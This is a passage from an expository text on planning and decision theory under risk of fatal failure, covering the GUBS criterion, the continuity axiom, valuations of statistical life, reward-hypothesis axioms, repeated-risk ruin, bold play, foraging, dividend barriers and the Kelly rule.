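The planner therefore prefers a route that is both more dangerous and slower when it succeeds, because its failures are quick and cheap.

The right average depends on what the cost measures. If it measures the time until a drone reaches the fire, failed runs are irrelevant. If it measures fuel or bottled oxygen from a shared store, failed runs count because they use up supplies too.

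### A bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado's own proposal is a compromise called GUBS, for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics. It gives each run a utility of

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not

where C is the total cost of the run and K is a fixed bonus for success. The function u falls as the cost rises, but stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. The planner maximises expected utility. If K is larger than the gap between the minimum and maximum of u, every run that reaches the goal is better than every run that fails, whatever the two runs cost.

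The planner may still accept a lower probability of success in return for a lower cost, but only up to a point. If u lies between 0 and 1, one policy can beat a safer one only if

(its probability of success) / (the safer policy's probability of success) > K / (K + 1)

To be preferred to a policy that always succeeds, a lower-cost policy must therefore succeed more than 50% of the time if K is 1, more than 90% if K is 9 and more than 99% if K is 99. Freire and Delgado compare a policy that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds 89% of the time at a cost of 1. Any K above 89 guarantees that the first is preferred, while a smaller K may favor the second. This guarantee holds in every problem because u is bounded. A finite failure penalty gives no such guarantee, since ordinary costs can grow large enough to outweigh it.

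In their experiments, Freire and Delgado used u(C) = e^(−0.1C). With this function, the person at the river swims unless K is above about 100 million. But the curve is so flat at high costs that the original objection applies again to high-cost tasks. A cost of 100 has a utility of only 0.000045. If K is 1 and every available policy costs at least 100 on every run, a gain of 0.005 percentage points in the probability of success outweighs any difference in cost between policies. With a function that falls more slowly, the same problem occurs at higher costs.

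The experiments used a river five columns wide and 100 rows long, with a 40%, 60% or 80% chance that the current would overcome each stroke. With K = 1, the agent reached the goal more than 96% of the time in all three versions, although the theoretical guarantee was only 50%. In the most dangerous version, GUBS reached the goal less often than planners with a finite penalty or discounting did at the same average cost. The gap was smaller when the function u fell more slowly.

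### Algorithms for GUBS

GUBS is harder to solve than lexical priority because the best action depends on the cost accumulated so far. The planner has to include that cost in the state, which can greatly increase the number of states. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, made this manageable when the utility function u is exponential. Once the accumulated cost is high enough, the remaining differences in u are too small to outweigh any difference in the probability of success. From then on the agent follows a version of the lexical rule, and the planner can stop tracking the cost.

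*Arbitrary trade-offs between cost and probability-to-goal and heuristic search algorithm* (Crispino, 2023) added a search method that can be faster when the problem is very large or a good initial estimate is available, though the simpler exact method can do better in other cases. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado) applied a method that samples possible futures.

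An operator is more likely to have a view about the probability of success than about K, and the bound above allows a rough conversion between them. If the best achievable probability is P\* and the operator requires at least p, then K = p/(P\* − p) is enough when u lies between 0 and 1. For example, K = 17 guarantees at least an 85% probability of success when the best achievable is 90%. In *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026) derive another formula for choosing K to meet a required probability. On two standard planning problems, their method had much lower expected costs than lexical planners.

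### Letting cost count among nearly equal plans

A simpler repair is to treat small differences in the probability of success as ties, but this can make the planner's preferences circular. Suppose plan A succeeds 80% of the time and takes 10 hours, plan B succeeds 79.5% of the time and takes 8 hours, and plan C succeeds 79% of the time and takes 6 hours. If differences of up to half a percentage point count as ties, B beats A and C beats B on time, but A beats C on probability of success.

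The party can avoid the circle by comparing every plan with the safest one. Plan A is the safest, but B is close enough to it, so the party chooses B because it is faster. If bad weather rules out A, B becomes the safest plan, C is now close enough to it, and the party chooses C. The party has changed its choice because it lost a plan it was not going to use.

A fixed minimum probability of success avoids both problems. In the drone paper, Roche and colleagues let the operator set this minimum, and their planner minimises the average cost of the successful runs. On 16 test problems, the average saving over lexical priority ranged from 10% to 50%, and the largest saving was 61%. These figures cover 20 minimums for each problem, some far too low for most real missions. On the map they examined most closely, the lexical plan always succeeded, at a cost of 47.1. The largest saving on that map,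 about 40%, came from a plan that succeeded on only 2% of runs.

Minimising the average cost of successful runs also gives a planner a reason to fail on purpose. Suppose a drone reaches the fire in 10 minutes on 90% of flights, while a headwind makes the other 10% take 40 minutes. If every drone continues, they all arrive, taking 13 minutes on average. If the operator requires only 90% to arrive, the planner can cut the average for successful flights to 10 minutes by abandoning every drone that meets a headwind. Roche and colleagues' algorithm works this way. It scores a successful run as its cost minus a constant and a failed run as zero, and minimises the expected score. Once a run is certain to cost more than the constant, failure scores better than success. The late drones could still have helped to fight the fire, and if abandoning them means letting them crash, the operator also loses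 the drones.

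## Whether death has a single finite price

The continuity axiom, which lexical priority violates, is one of the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the basis of expected utility theory in the 1940s. They concern preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
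- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, and the same holds for any other odds.
- Continuity: if someone prefers A to B and B to C, there is a probability p, above 0 and below 1, at which they are indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

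Someone who satisfies all four ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number, their utility.

The standard test of the continuity axiom compares your present life plus a penny, your present life, and death today. The axiom requires that some nonzero chance of death be small enough for you to accept it in exchange for the penny. Someone who would refuse the penny at any risk of death, however small, can't give death a finite utility on the same scale as the penny.

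### Accepting small risks every day

Defenders of continuity usually answer that people accept small risks of death for small gains all the time, for instance when they drive across town to save a little money. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, mention crossing a busy street to hunt for a bargain and driving without a seat belt. They reply that this behaviour doesn't establish continuity as an axiom of rationality, because that would also require refusing such risks to be unreasonable.

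A stronger argument comes from adding up the refusals. Suppose someone turns down a penny for a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and does so a million times. They give up 10,000 pounds to avoid a total risk of about one in a thousand. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a refusal can be reasonable as an isolated decision even if a policy of always refusing is not. That may justify a refusal by someone who faces a single unusual offer, but it's little help to a planner, which has to choose a policy.

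Another argument tries to justify risking disaster by starting from smaller risks that almost everyone accepts. The philosopher Larry Temkin imagined a series of annual incomes that starts above $1 million and falls to nothing one dollar at a time. At each income, a good enough chance of gaining a dollar seems to justify some risk of losing one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that Temkin's proof assumed what it set out to show, but they supplied a better one.

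Suppose five outcomes run from a, the best, to e, the worst, and each of b, c and d is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the outcome above it and a 40% chance of the one below. Then b is as good as a lottery between a and c. Replacing c with its matching lottery, and then d with its own, gives a lottery as good as b that ends in e with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, and at best ends in a. Someone who accepts each of these comparisons therefore accepts a risk of the worst outcome for a chance of the slight improvement from b to a. A longer series makes that risk smaller but never removes it.

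The argument also applies to death, since forty years of remaining life can shrink to nothing in about 14,600 steps of one day. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz would block it by denying that every small step is acceptable. Somewhere the series passes from satisfactory outcomes to unsatisfactory ones, and a person might reasonably refuse any risk of crossing that line. The line is vague, so no single step looks like the exception. This answer is consistent, but it means that at some point no chance of gaining a day of life could justify any risk of losing one.

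### Utility as a list of numbers

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if a person's preferences satisfy the other three axioms, expected utility can still represent them without continuity, but each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one. The person compares two lists by the first entry that differs, as a dictionary orders words.

Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list, but Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a condition under which it has two entries. Their "Safety First" axiom introduces an outcome so bad that any lottery with some chance of it is worse than every lottery with none. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. Each safe outcome then has the utility (0, v), where v is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0).

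Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of death and otherwise gives a utility of 12, while another has a 0.9% chance of death and otherwise gives a utility of 1. Their expected utilities are (−0.01, 11.88) and (−0.009, 0.991), so the second plan ranks higher. Any chance of death, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative, so there is no break-even probability at which a gamble between a good safe outcome and death is as good as a lesser safe outcome.

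A person who refuses any risk of death for a penny, at every level of wealth, must also refuse any risk of death for a million pounds if they keep the other three axioms. In Hausner's representation, each penny is worth infinitely little to them compared with the difference between living and dying, and so are a hundred million pennies together. To accept a small risk for a million pounds, they have to accept some risk for a penny at some level of wealth or give up another axiom.

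Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also raise the objection from the river example. Life and death may be all-or-nothing, they argue, but the probability of death varies smoothly, so tiny differences in that probability decide the ranking.

### Chichilnisky's axioms for catastrophes

In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000), the economist Graciela Chichilnisky argues that expected utility gives rare catastrophes too little weight. Her main concern is environmental risk such as climate change. She calls a ranking insensitive to small-probability events if, for any two options, there is some probability ε such that changing what happens in events less likely than ε cannot alter their order. She proves that expected utility is insensitive in this sense when utility is bounded.

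For example, suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and one option's expected utility is 0.03 higher than another's. Events with a total probability below 1% can change each option's expected utility by less than 0.01, so the first option stays ahead whatever happens in them. But the threshold ε depends on the two options. If their expected utilities are close enough, a one-in-a-million chance of death can still decide between them. Expected utility therefore doesn't ignore rare events, and the lemma is weaker than the word "insensitive" suggests.

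Chichilnisky's alternative has three axioms. The ranking has to respond continuously to changes in the utilities, which is a different requirement from von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity. It also has to be sensitive to small-probability events and to large-probability ones. She proves that every such ranking has the form

W = λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × Φ, with λ between 0 and 1

The term Φ depends only on the most remote possibilities. In her example with an infinite list of states, Φ is the limit of utility along the list, so changing the outcome in any finite number of states does not affect it.

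This makes the theory hard to use for the death of one person or the loss of one machine. In a model with finitely many possible states, ε can be smaller than the probability of every event that could happen, so every ranking counts as insensitive and fails the second axiom. Chichilnisky's example is an electricity company that maximises expected output while minimising the probability of a blackout. If the company combines the two aims with a fixed weight, it maximises expected utility with a finite failure penalty, which is insensitive by her lemma.

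Her theory may still describe how people react. In *The influence of fear in decisions*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) found that fear led some experimental subjects to focus excessively on the catastrophic outcome in a lottery. This is evidence about psychology, and doesn't show that a planner should do the same.

### A finite utility without a fixed price

Accepting continuity gives death a finite utility, but it doesn't give death a constant price in money. Suppose that living with wealth w has a utility of

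u(w) = 1 − k/w, with k = 200,000

and that death has a utility of 0. More wealth always helps, but utility never reaches 1. A person with 1,000,000 has a utility of 0.8. At a wealth of 200,000, this person would be indifferent between living and dying.

To accept a probability p of death, the person needs a payment c that leaves expected utility unchanged. Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, write this condition as u(w) = (1 − p) u(w + c). For this person, the solution is c = 800,000 p/(0.2 − p). The most the person would pay to remove an existing risk p is 4,000,000 p/(1 + 4p). Dividing each amount by p gives the corresponding price per death.

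| Risk of death | Payment needed to accept it | Price per death | Most they would pay to remove it | Price per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4 | 4 million | 4 | 4 million |
| 1% | 42,100 | 4.2 million | 38,500 | 3.8 million |
| 10% | 800,000 | 8 million | 286,000 | 2.9 million |
| 19% | 15.2 million | 80 million | 432,000 | 2.3 million |
| 20% | No sum is enough | – | 444,000 | 2.2 million |
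| Certain death | No sum is enough | – | 800,000 | 0.8 million |

With a 20% risk of death, even unlimited wealth could only raise expected utility towards 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which the person already has, so no sum can compensate for a risk of 20% or more. This is consistent with the continuity axiom, which guarantees only that for every prize there is some risk of death small enough to accept.

The price per death rises with the risk because the person can enjoy the money only if they survive, and because each additional unit of money is worth less than the one before. If utility were equal to wealth, only the first reason would apply, and the price per death would be w/(1 − p), where w is the person's wealth and p is the probability of death. For a person with 1 million, that is about 1 million for a tiny risk and 2 million for a 50% risk. The owner of a machine, by contrast, keeps the payment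 even if the machine is lost. If the owner also values every unit of money equally, the price per loss of a given machine is the same at any risk.

In the table, death always reduces utility by 0.8, and a planner that maximises expected utility with this fixed loss would reproduce every row. The varying price is therefore compatible with a finite failure penalty in units of utility, but it is a reason not to use a fixed sum of money as the penalty when risks are large. With a penalty of 4 million, a planner would accept a 10% risk of death for 400,000, half of what the person would demand.

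For small risks, the price per death is close to u/u′, where u is the utility of the person's current wealth, u′ is the extra utility from one more unit of wealth, and death has a utility of 0. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz introduced this ratio in 1977 as the "fear of ruin". Here u is 0.8 and u′ is 0.0000002, which gives 4 million. Doubling the person's wealth raises the figure to 18 million, because the person has more to lose and gains less from each additional unit. Foncel and Treich prove that, for a risk of ruin of any size, someone with a greater fear of ruin at every level of wealth needs a larger payment to accept the risk and will pay more to remove it.

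### The black pill and the white pill

Ronald Howard developed a more detailed model in *On Making Life and Death Decisions* (1980), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard asks how much money a person would demand to swallow a black pill that kills painlessly with probability p. He also asks how much the person would pay for a white pill that removes an existing probability p of death.

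The model combines a person's yearly consumption, chances of surviving to each age and attitude to risk. It assumes the person uses any payment to buy a fairly priced annuity that provides a steady income for life. *A Prescriptive Model for Health Safety and Consumption Decisions* (2022) drops this assumption and lets people borrow and lend as their health and income change.

Howard's main example is a 25-year-old man who can spend $20,000 a year beyond bare survival. He would have to be paid $243 to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death, which is equivalent to $2.43 million per death. The required payment rises almost in proportion to the risk up to about 1%, then rises faster, and becomes infinite at 10.3%. No amount of money would persuade him to play Russian roulette, where the risk is one in six. As in the table, this is because his utility has an upper limit.

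The figures for the white pill are very different when the risk is large. To avoid certain death, he can pay at most $363,000, the lump-sum value of all his future consumption beyond survival. Howard uses this contrast to answer a common objection to putting a value on life, arguing that a person can consistently refuse any finite offer for their life and still have a limit on what they can pay to save it.

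For small risks, the two pills give the same price per unit of risk, so one price is enough. Howard introduced the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which the man in the example values at $2.43. This price is valid up to about 1,000 micromorts, or a 0.1% risk of death. Motor vehicles killed about 270 of every million Americans in 1966, so he would pay about $656 a year to remove that risk. The risk from falls was 100 micromorts, which he would pay $243 to remove. But a member of the audience at Howard's talk pointed out that about 90% of people who die from falls are 65 or older, so a young man should use a much lower figure.

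The price also depends on Howard's assumptions. It is proportional to yearly consumption if tolerance for risk rises at the same rate. Cutting the interest rate from 10% to 2.5% raises the price from $1.42 million to $3.62 million. When Howard tried the method with classes, some people's values came to $1 million and others' to $50 million.

### What official values measure

Governments use a similar number, the value of a statistical life, to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation (2013) defines it as the additional cost that people would bear for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. If a new crash barrier reduces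 each of a million drivers' risk of death by one in a million, it prevents one expected death. Valuing that at $14.2 million assumes that the drivers would pay an average of $14.20 each.

The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department attributes the rise to higher prices and real incomes.

The official value is therefore a rate of exchange between money and small risks. It doesn't measure how much a particular person is worth to other people or what would compensate someone for certain death, and it doesn't apply to large risks. A 10% risk to one person and a one-in-a-million risk to each of 100,000 people both add 0.1 expected deaths, but the table shows that the first can require far more compensation.

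A single national figure also hides differences between people. A rich person would usually pay more than a poor one to avoid the same risk, and officials may not want safety rules to reflect that. Age is also disputed. In April 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that doubled the value for children. In February 2026 it withdrew the guidance and returned to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Federal Register notice (2026) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission in 2023 that its approach had "no sound rationale".

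Howard rejected this kind of use. He thought people could set a price on risks to their own lives, or ask someone else to do so for them, but that nobody should set it without their consent. He told his audience he hoped public officials would not adopt his model.

### Which goals a single reward can express

The question of a finite price also affects how a designer can specify a goal for a learning agent. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove exactly when a single reward signal can express a goal, as the reward hypothesis holds it always can. The designer's preferences have to satisfy the four axioms above and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth axiom, placing the same step t before two possible histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. All five axioms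 hold if and only if there are rewards r and discount factors γ such that

utility of (t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × utility of h

for every step t and history h. A step with a discount factor of 0 makes everything after it irrelevant, just like entering an absorbing state with no further reward.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a designer who writes down a reward function accepts all five axioms, whether or not they suit the goal. Someone who says that life has no price could be rejecting either completeness or continuity. They reject completeness if they mean that nobody can compare lives with money. They reject continuity if they mean that the two can be compared, but any chance of saving a life outweighs any amount of money.

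Of the first four axioms, a lexical ranking violates only continuity. A cap on the probability of failure also violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained problems in general. For example, the driver with a 1% limit prefers path A, with a cost of 20 and a risk of 0.5%, to path B, with a cost of 10 and a risk of 1.5%. If there is also a safe path with a cost of 40, a coin flip between A and the safe path has an average cost of 30 and a risk of 0.25%. A coin flip between B and the safe path has an average cost of 25 and a risk of 0.75%. Both flips are within the limit, so the driver's preference reverses in favor of the flip that includes B.

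A lexical ranking can satisfy or violate the fifth axiom, depending on how it breaks ties. For example, suppose two gambles each carry a 50% chance of death. The first leads to either immediate death or safety after an hour, and the second to either immediate safety or death after an hour. With no discounting, the fifth axiom requires indifference between the two. A planner that counts the time of every run is indifferent, because both gambles take half an hour on average. A planner that counts only the time of successful runs prefers the second, so it violates the fifth axiom as well as continuity. The Safety First model has the same feature, because it treats all unsafe histories as equally bad, however long they last.

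Giving up continuity doesn't usually force an agent to randomise. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite problem with lexicographic rewards has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, which is not generally true under a chance constraint. The proof requires every reward entry to have a discount factor below 1, but in the Safety First model the factor on the safety entry is exactly 1. This can cause problems for the party at the high camp, because waiting there forever appears to preserve its chance of survival.

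These results concern goals that a designer states without knowing the environment. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler, single-number reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment, as it was in the threshold theorems for finite penalties.

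## What repeated risk does to the best decision rule

A planner can use a penalty for death to decide what to do about a single risk, but most missions repeat the same risk many times. With a hazard of 1% per step, the probability of surviving n steps is 0.99^n, which is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and about 5% after 300. A smaller hazard only delays the decline. At 0.01% per step, the probability of survival falls to 5% after 30,000 steps.

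### Hazards that shrink

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base a policy argument on this arithmetic. Someone who accepts a small risk of ruin because it seems reasonable will accept the next one for the same reason, and so will eventually be ruined with probability 1. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of ruin to society as if the ruin were inevitable.

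Ruin is certain if the hazard never falls below some fixed level. If the hazard keeps falling, the result depends on how fast. Suppose that the hazard at step t is 1/(t + 1), so that it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The probability of surviving n steps is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

The probability of survival tends to zero, even though each step is safer than the one before. If the hazard at step t is 1/(t + 1)² instead (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), the probability of surviving n steps is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which tends to one half.

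| Steps | Average hazard with 1/(t + 1) | Survival | Average hazard with 1/(t + 1)² | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 9.1% | 5.6% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 1.0% | 0.64% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.006% | 50.0% |

An agent's hazard at each step is its probability of fatal failure, given that it has survived so far. If no single step is certain to be fatal, the agent has some chance of surviving forever if and only if its hazards have a finite sum. Hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … have an infinite sum, so the agent is certain to fail eventually, while hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … sum to about 0.645, so it may survive forever. The average hazard tends to zero in both cases, so both eventually satisfy any limit above zero on average risk per step. Such a limit therefore can't guarantee any chance of surviving forever.

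Averaging an uncertain hazard is also misleading, because a planner needs the probability of surviving the whole sequence, and the average risk per step does not determine it. Suppose a machine has a constant hazard of either 0 or 2% per step, with equal probability. The risk on the first step is 1%, but the probability of surviving 300 steps is about 50%, ten times as high as with a known hazard of 1%.

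Some policies can be better than others even when all of them end in ruin. If no policy can bring the hazard below one in a million per step, ruin has probability 1 under every policy, but a hazard of 1% allows 100 steps on average and a hazard of 0.01% allows 10,000. Repeating a reasonable risk is not always a mistake, either. The choice to double the machine's earnings by accepting a 1% hazard is the same at every step, and the Bellman equation already includes all the later risks.

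Taleb and colleagues also argue that harm lasting forever is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any probability of it. If every option carries some risk of such harm, all the options tie, as the rover's two routes did, unless discounting or a background hazard makes the loss finite. Taleb and colleagues avoid the tie by treating some risks as practically zero, because life on Earth has survived natural variation for 3 billion years. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, but they consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. Their rule depends heavily on first judging which risks could ruin everything.

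### Bold and timid play

Avoiding ruin can also require a large gamble. Suppose a gambler has 20, owes 40 by the morning and can raise the money only by betting on red at an American roulette wheel. Each bet pays even money and wins with probability 18/38. If the gambler always stakes the same amount and needs m more wins than losses, the probability of reaching 40 before 0 is

1 / (1 + (20/18)^m)

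| Stake | Wins needed in excess of losses | Probability of reaching 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 47.4% |
| 10 | 2 | 44.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 39.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 10.8% |

The casino keeps an average of 1/19 of every amount staked, so a single bet of 20 costs the gambler 1.05 on average. Betting 1 at a time until reaching 40 or 0 takes about 298 bets and costs 15.7 on average. Each loss is smaller, but the gambler is exposed to the casino's advantage many more times.

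Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that bold play is optimal in an unfavourable even-money game. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, defines bold play as staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With a fortune of 30 and a target of 40, the gambler stakes 10, and after a loss stakes the remaining 20. If the game is favourable and the gambler has to bet in whole units, the best strategy is to bet one unit at a time. When each bet wins with probability 20/38, a gambler who starts with 20 reaches 40 with probability 52.6% by making a single bet of 20, and 89.2% by making bets of 1.

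A deadline can make bold betting useful even in a favourable game. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) considers a gambler who wants to turn 100 into 200 and wins each bet with probability 3/5. Betting all 100 at once finishes after one bet but succeeds only 60% of the time. Betting 1 at a time is almost certain to succeed without a time limit, but it takes about 500 bets on average and cannot succeed in fewer than 100.

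Bold play is also not always best when the casino limits the stake. Suppose the target is 100, the limit is 30 and the gambler has 49. If the gambler stakes 30 and loses, three wins in a row take the remaining 19 only to 38, 68 and 98. Staking 29 instead leaves 20 after a loss, and three wins then reach 40, 70 and 100. With either stake, winning the first bet leaves the gambler one win from the target. The smaller stake is therefore better if the chance of winning each bet is low enough. Schweinsberg proves that in every unfavourable game, bold play is suboptimal from some starting fortunes whenever the limit is an irrational fraction of the target.

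The gambler should be bold because staying at 20 counts as failure. A planner that gives survival lexical priority would recommend the single bet if the gambler would die without paying the debt, and leaving the casino if 20 were enough to live on. Its priorities are the same in both cases, but the dangerous states are different.

### Hungry animals and variable food

Foraging animals face a similar problem when they need a minimum amount of food to survive the night. Suppose a small bird can visit one of two feeders before dark. One always has 3 seeds, and the other has 0 or 6 with equal probability.

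| Seeds the bird still needs | Survival with the constant feeder | Survival with the variable feeder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 to 6 | 0% | 50% |
| More than 6 | 0% | 0% |

Both feeders supply 3 seeds on average. A bird that needs 2 should choose the constant feeder, and one that needs 5 should choose the variable one. This is the energy-budget rule, which predicts that animals avoid variability when they expect to meet their needs and seek it when they expect to fall short. The rule concerns variability in food, whereas the asset-protection principle concerns the danger of being eaten.

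*Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes the classic experiment by Thomas Caraco and colleagues on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. One feeding station always offered the same number of seeds, while the other offered a varying number with the same average. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the constant station, and birds running short preferred the variable one. The researchers used these choices to estimate a curve of how much the birds valued each number of seeds. It was concave for well-fed birds, so each extra seed added less value than the last, and convex for hungry birds, so each extra seed added more.

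Later evidence for the rule is mixed. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* finds only weak support for it in an extensive literature. *Risk-sensitive foraging does not explain condition-dependent choices in settling reef fish larvae* notes that the simple version often fails to explain experimental data, but that more sophisticated versions fit better. In one such version, Lim and colleagues replace the switch between two attitudes with a continuous curve on which animals become indifferent to variability at very high and very low energy budgets. The first and last rows of the table show why, since the choice of feeder makes no difference to a bird that is already safe or to one that will die whichever it chooses.

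Two experiments from 2025 also gave mixed results. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, lizards that could feed daily preferred the constant option, while lizards that had gone 48 hours without food chose the variable option more often. The researchers did not measure the animals' energy budgets directly. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable food patches when travel between patches was short, but were indifferent when it was long. The rats tolerated variability more in the poorer environment, as the rule suggests, but did not prefer it.

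### De Finetti's dividend problem

In the casino and feeder examples, the agent wants only to survive or reach a target. In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied an insurance company that aims instead to pay dividends to its owners. Ruin theory had dealt with how likely such a company was to run out of money. According to *Convexity and smoothness of scale functions and de Finetti's control problem* (2008), de Finetti wanted to make the subject more realistic by allowing the company to pay dividends until ruin. The company chooses the payments that maximise their expected discounted total, and ruin is absorbing but carries no penalty.

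In the original model, the company's surplus rises or falls by 1 in each period. *On optimality of the barrier strategy for a general Levy risk process* (2011) reports de Finetti's finding that it is optimal for the company to follow a barrier strategy, paying out everything above a fixed level and nothing below it. *Optimal investment policy and dividend payment strategy in an insurance company* (2010) shows that more complicated patterns of claims can require other strategies.

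Suppose that the surplus rises with probability 60% and falls with probability 40%, that the company fails when the surplus reaches 0, and that γ = 0.99. For a barrier at b, the value of a surplus x between 1 and b satisfies

V(x) = 0.99 × [0.6 V(x + 1) + 0.4 V(x − 1)], with V(0) = 0 and V(b + 1) = V(b) + 1

Under the last condition, a company that rises one unit above the barrier pays out that unit and returns to b. Solving the equations for each possible b shows that the best barrier is 9 and a company starting there is worth about 19.5.

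This policy makes ruin certain. The surplus never stays above 9, so nine losses in a row are enough to ruin the company, and such a run will eventually happen. Starting at the barrier, the company lasts about 517 periods on average. If it never paid a dividend, its probability of ever failing from there would be (2/3)^9, or 2.6%. The company gives up a 97.4% chance of lasting forever because a dividend 517 periods away is worth only about 0.5% as much as one today. The extra safety of a larger reserve would not justify the delay in payments.

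Treating failure as only the loss of the future therefore gives the company a reason to keep a reserve, but not to try to last forever. A more patient company sets a higher barrier, but its ruin is still certain. With γ = 0.999, the best barrier is 21 and the average life is about 75,000 periods. A failure penalty has a similar effect. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 100, about five times the company's value, the best barrier is 14 and the average life is about 4,300 periods.

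Accepting certain ruin is not a mistake if only the owners' dividends matter. But ruin may also leave policyholders with unpaid claims, and the calculation omits these losses unless someone adds a penalty or a constraint. Putting survival first would be no more useful. Every dividend raises the probability of ruin, so the company would never pay one.

*Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin contraint* (2014) adds a requirement that discourages early ruin and handles it with a multiplier Λ, which acts like extra income the company receives while it survives. Every sufficiently high barrier is optimal for exactly one value of Λ. *Optimality of refraction strategies for a constrained dividend problem* (2018) derives a similar relationship in another version of the problem. A regulator who sets a minimum reserve therefore implicitly assigns a monetary value to the company's survival.

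### One gambler and many gamblers

Repeated risk has also led some researchers to question the use of expected values. If 100 people each take a 1% risk of ruin once, about 99 survive, but one person who takes the same risk 100 times has only about a 37% chance of surviving. Multiplying the average result of one gamble by 100 would be a serious mistake for this person, because ruin in any gamble rules out gains from later ones.

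A planner can easily avoid this mistake and still use expected values by averaging over complete histories, as the Bellman equation does when ruin is an absorbing state.

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann make a different argument, about gains and losses that compound. They use a fair coin that multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. The average of these factors is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a gambler who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5% per toss. If each gambler starts with $1, average wealth after 100 tosses is about $132, while the median is about half a cent. More than half of the average comes from gamblers with at least 71 heads, who make up about 16 in every million.

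Here, a quantity is ergodic if its average over many copies of a process equals its long-run average along a single copy. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, but the change in its logarithm is. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore propose that people should maximise the growth of wealth over time, and that they need no separate utility function. This means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth for compounding gambles, and expected wealth for gambles that add or subtract fixed amounts.

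None of this depends on an absorbing state. In the compounding game, nearly everyone's wealth shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and a long enough run of heads would restore any loss. If each head instead adds 50 cents and each tail takes away 40 cents, whatever the gambler's wealth, the average gain is 5 cents per toss, both across many gamblers and over time for anyone who can borrow without limit. But for someone who starts with $1 and has to stop when the money runs out, running out is an absorbing state, and the chance of eventually reaching it is more than 50%.

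Peters and Gell-Mann say that their methods were not developed for cases such as a bet on a coin toss after which the player drops dead.

### The Kelly rule

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth in 1956. The Kelly rule tells a gambler what fraction of their wealth to stake on a favourable bet. Suppose the gambler in the compounding game can keep some money aside, and stakes a fraction f on each toss. Wealth is then multiplied by 1 + 0.5f on heads and 1 − 0.4f on tails, so the gambler chooses f to maximise

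½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

The answer is f = 0.25. The table shows the results of 100 tosses for a gambler who starts with $1.

| Fraction staked | Average final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $1.86 | $1.59 | 82% |
| 25% (Kelly) | $3.46 | $1.86 | 69% |
| 50% | $11.81 | $1.00 | 46% |
| 100% | $132 | $0.005 | 14% |

Larger stakes keep raising a gambler's average final wealth, but beyond the Kelly fraction they lower the median. At twice the Kelly fraction, the median gambler gains nothing.

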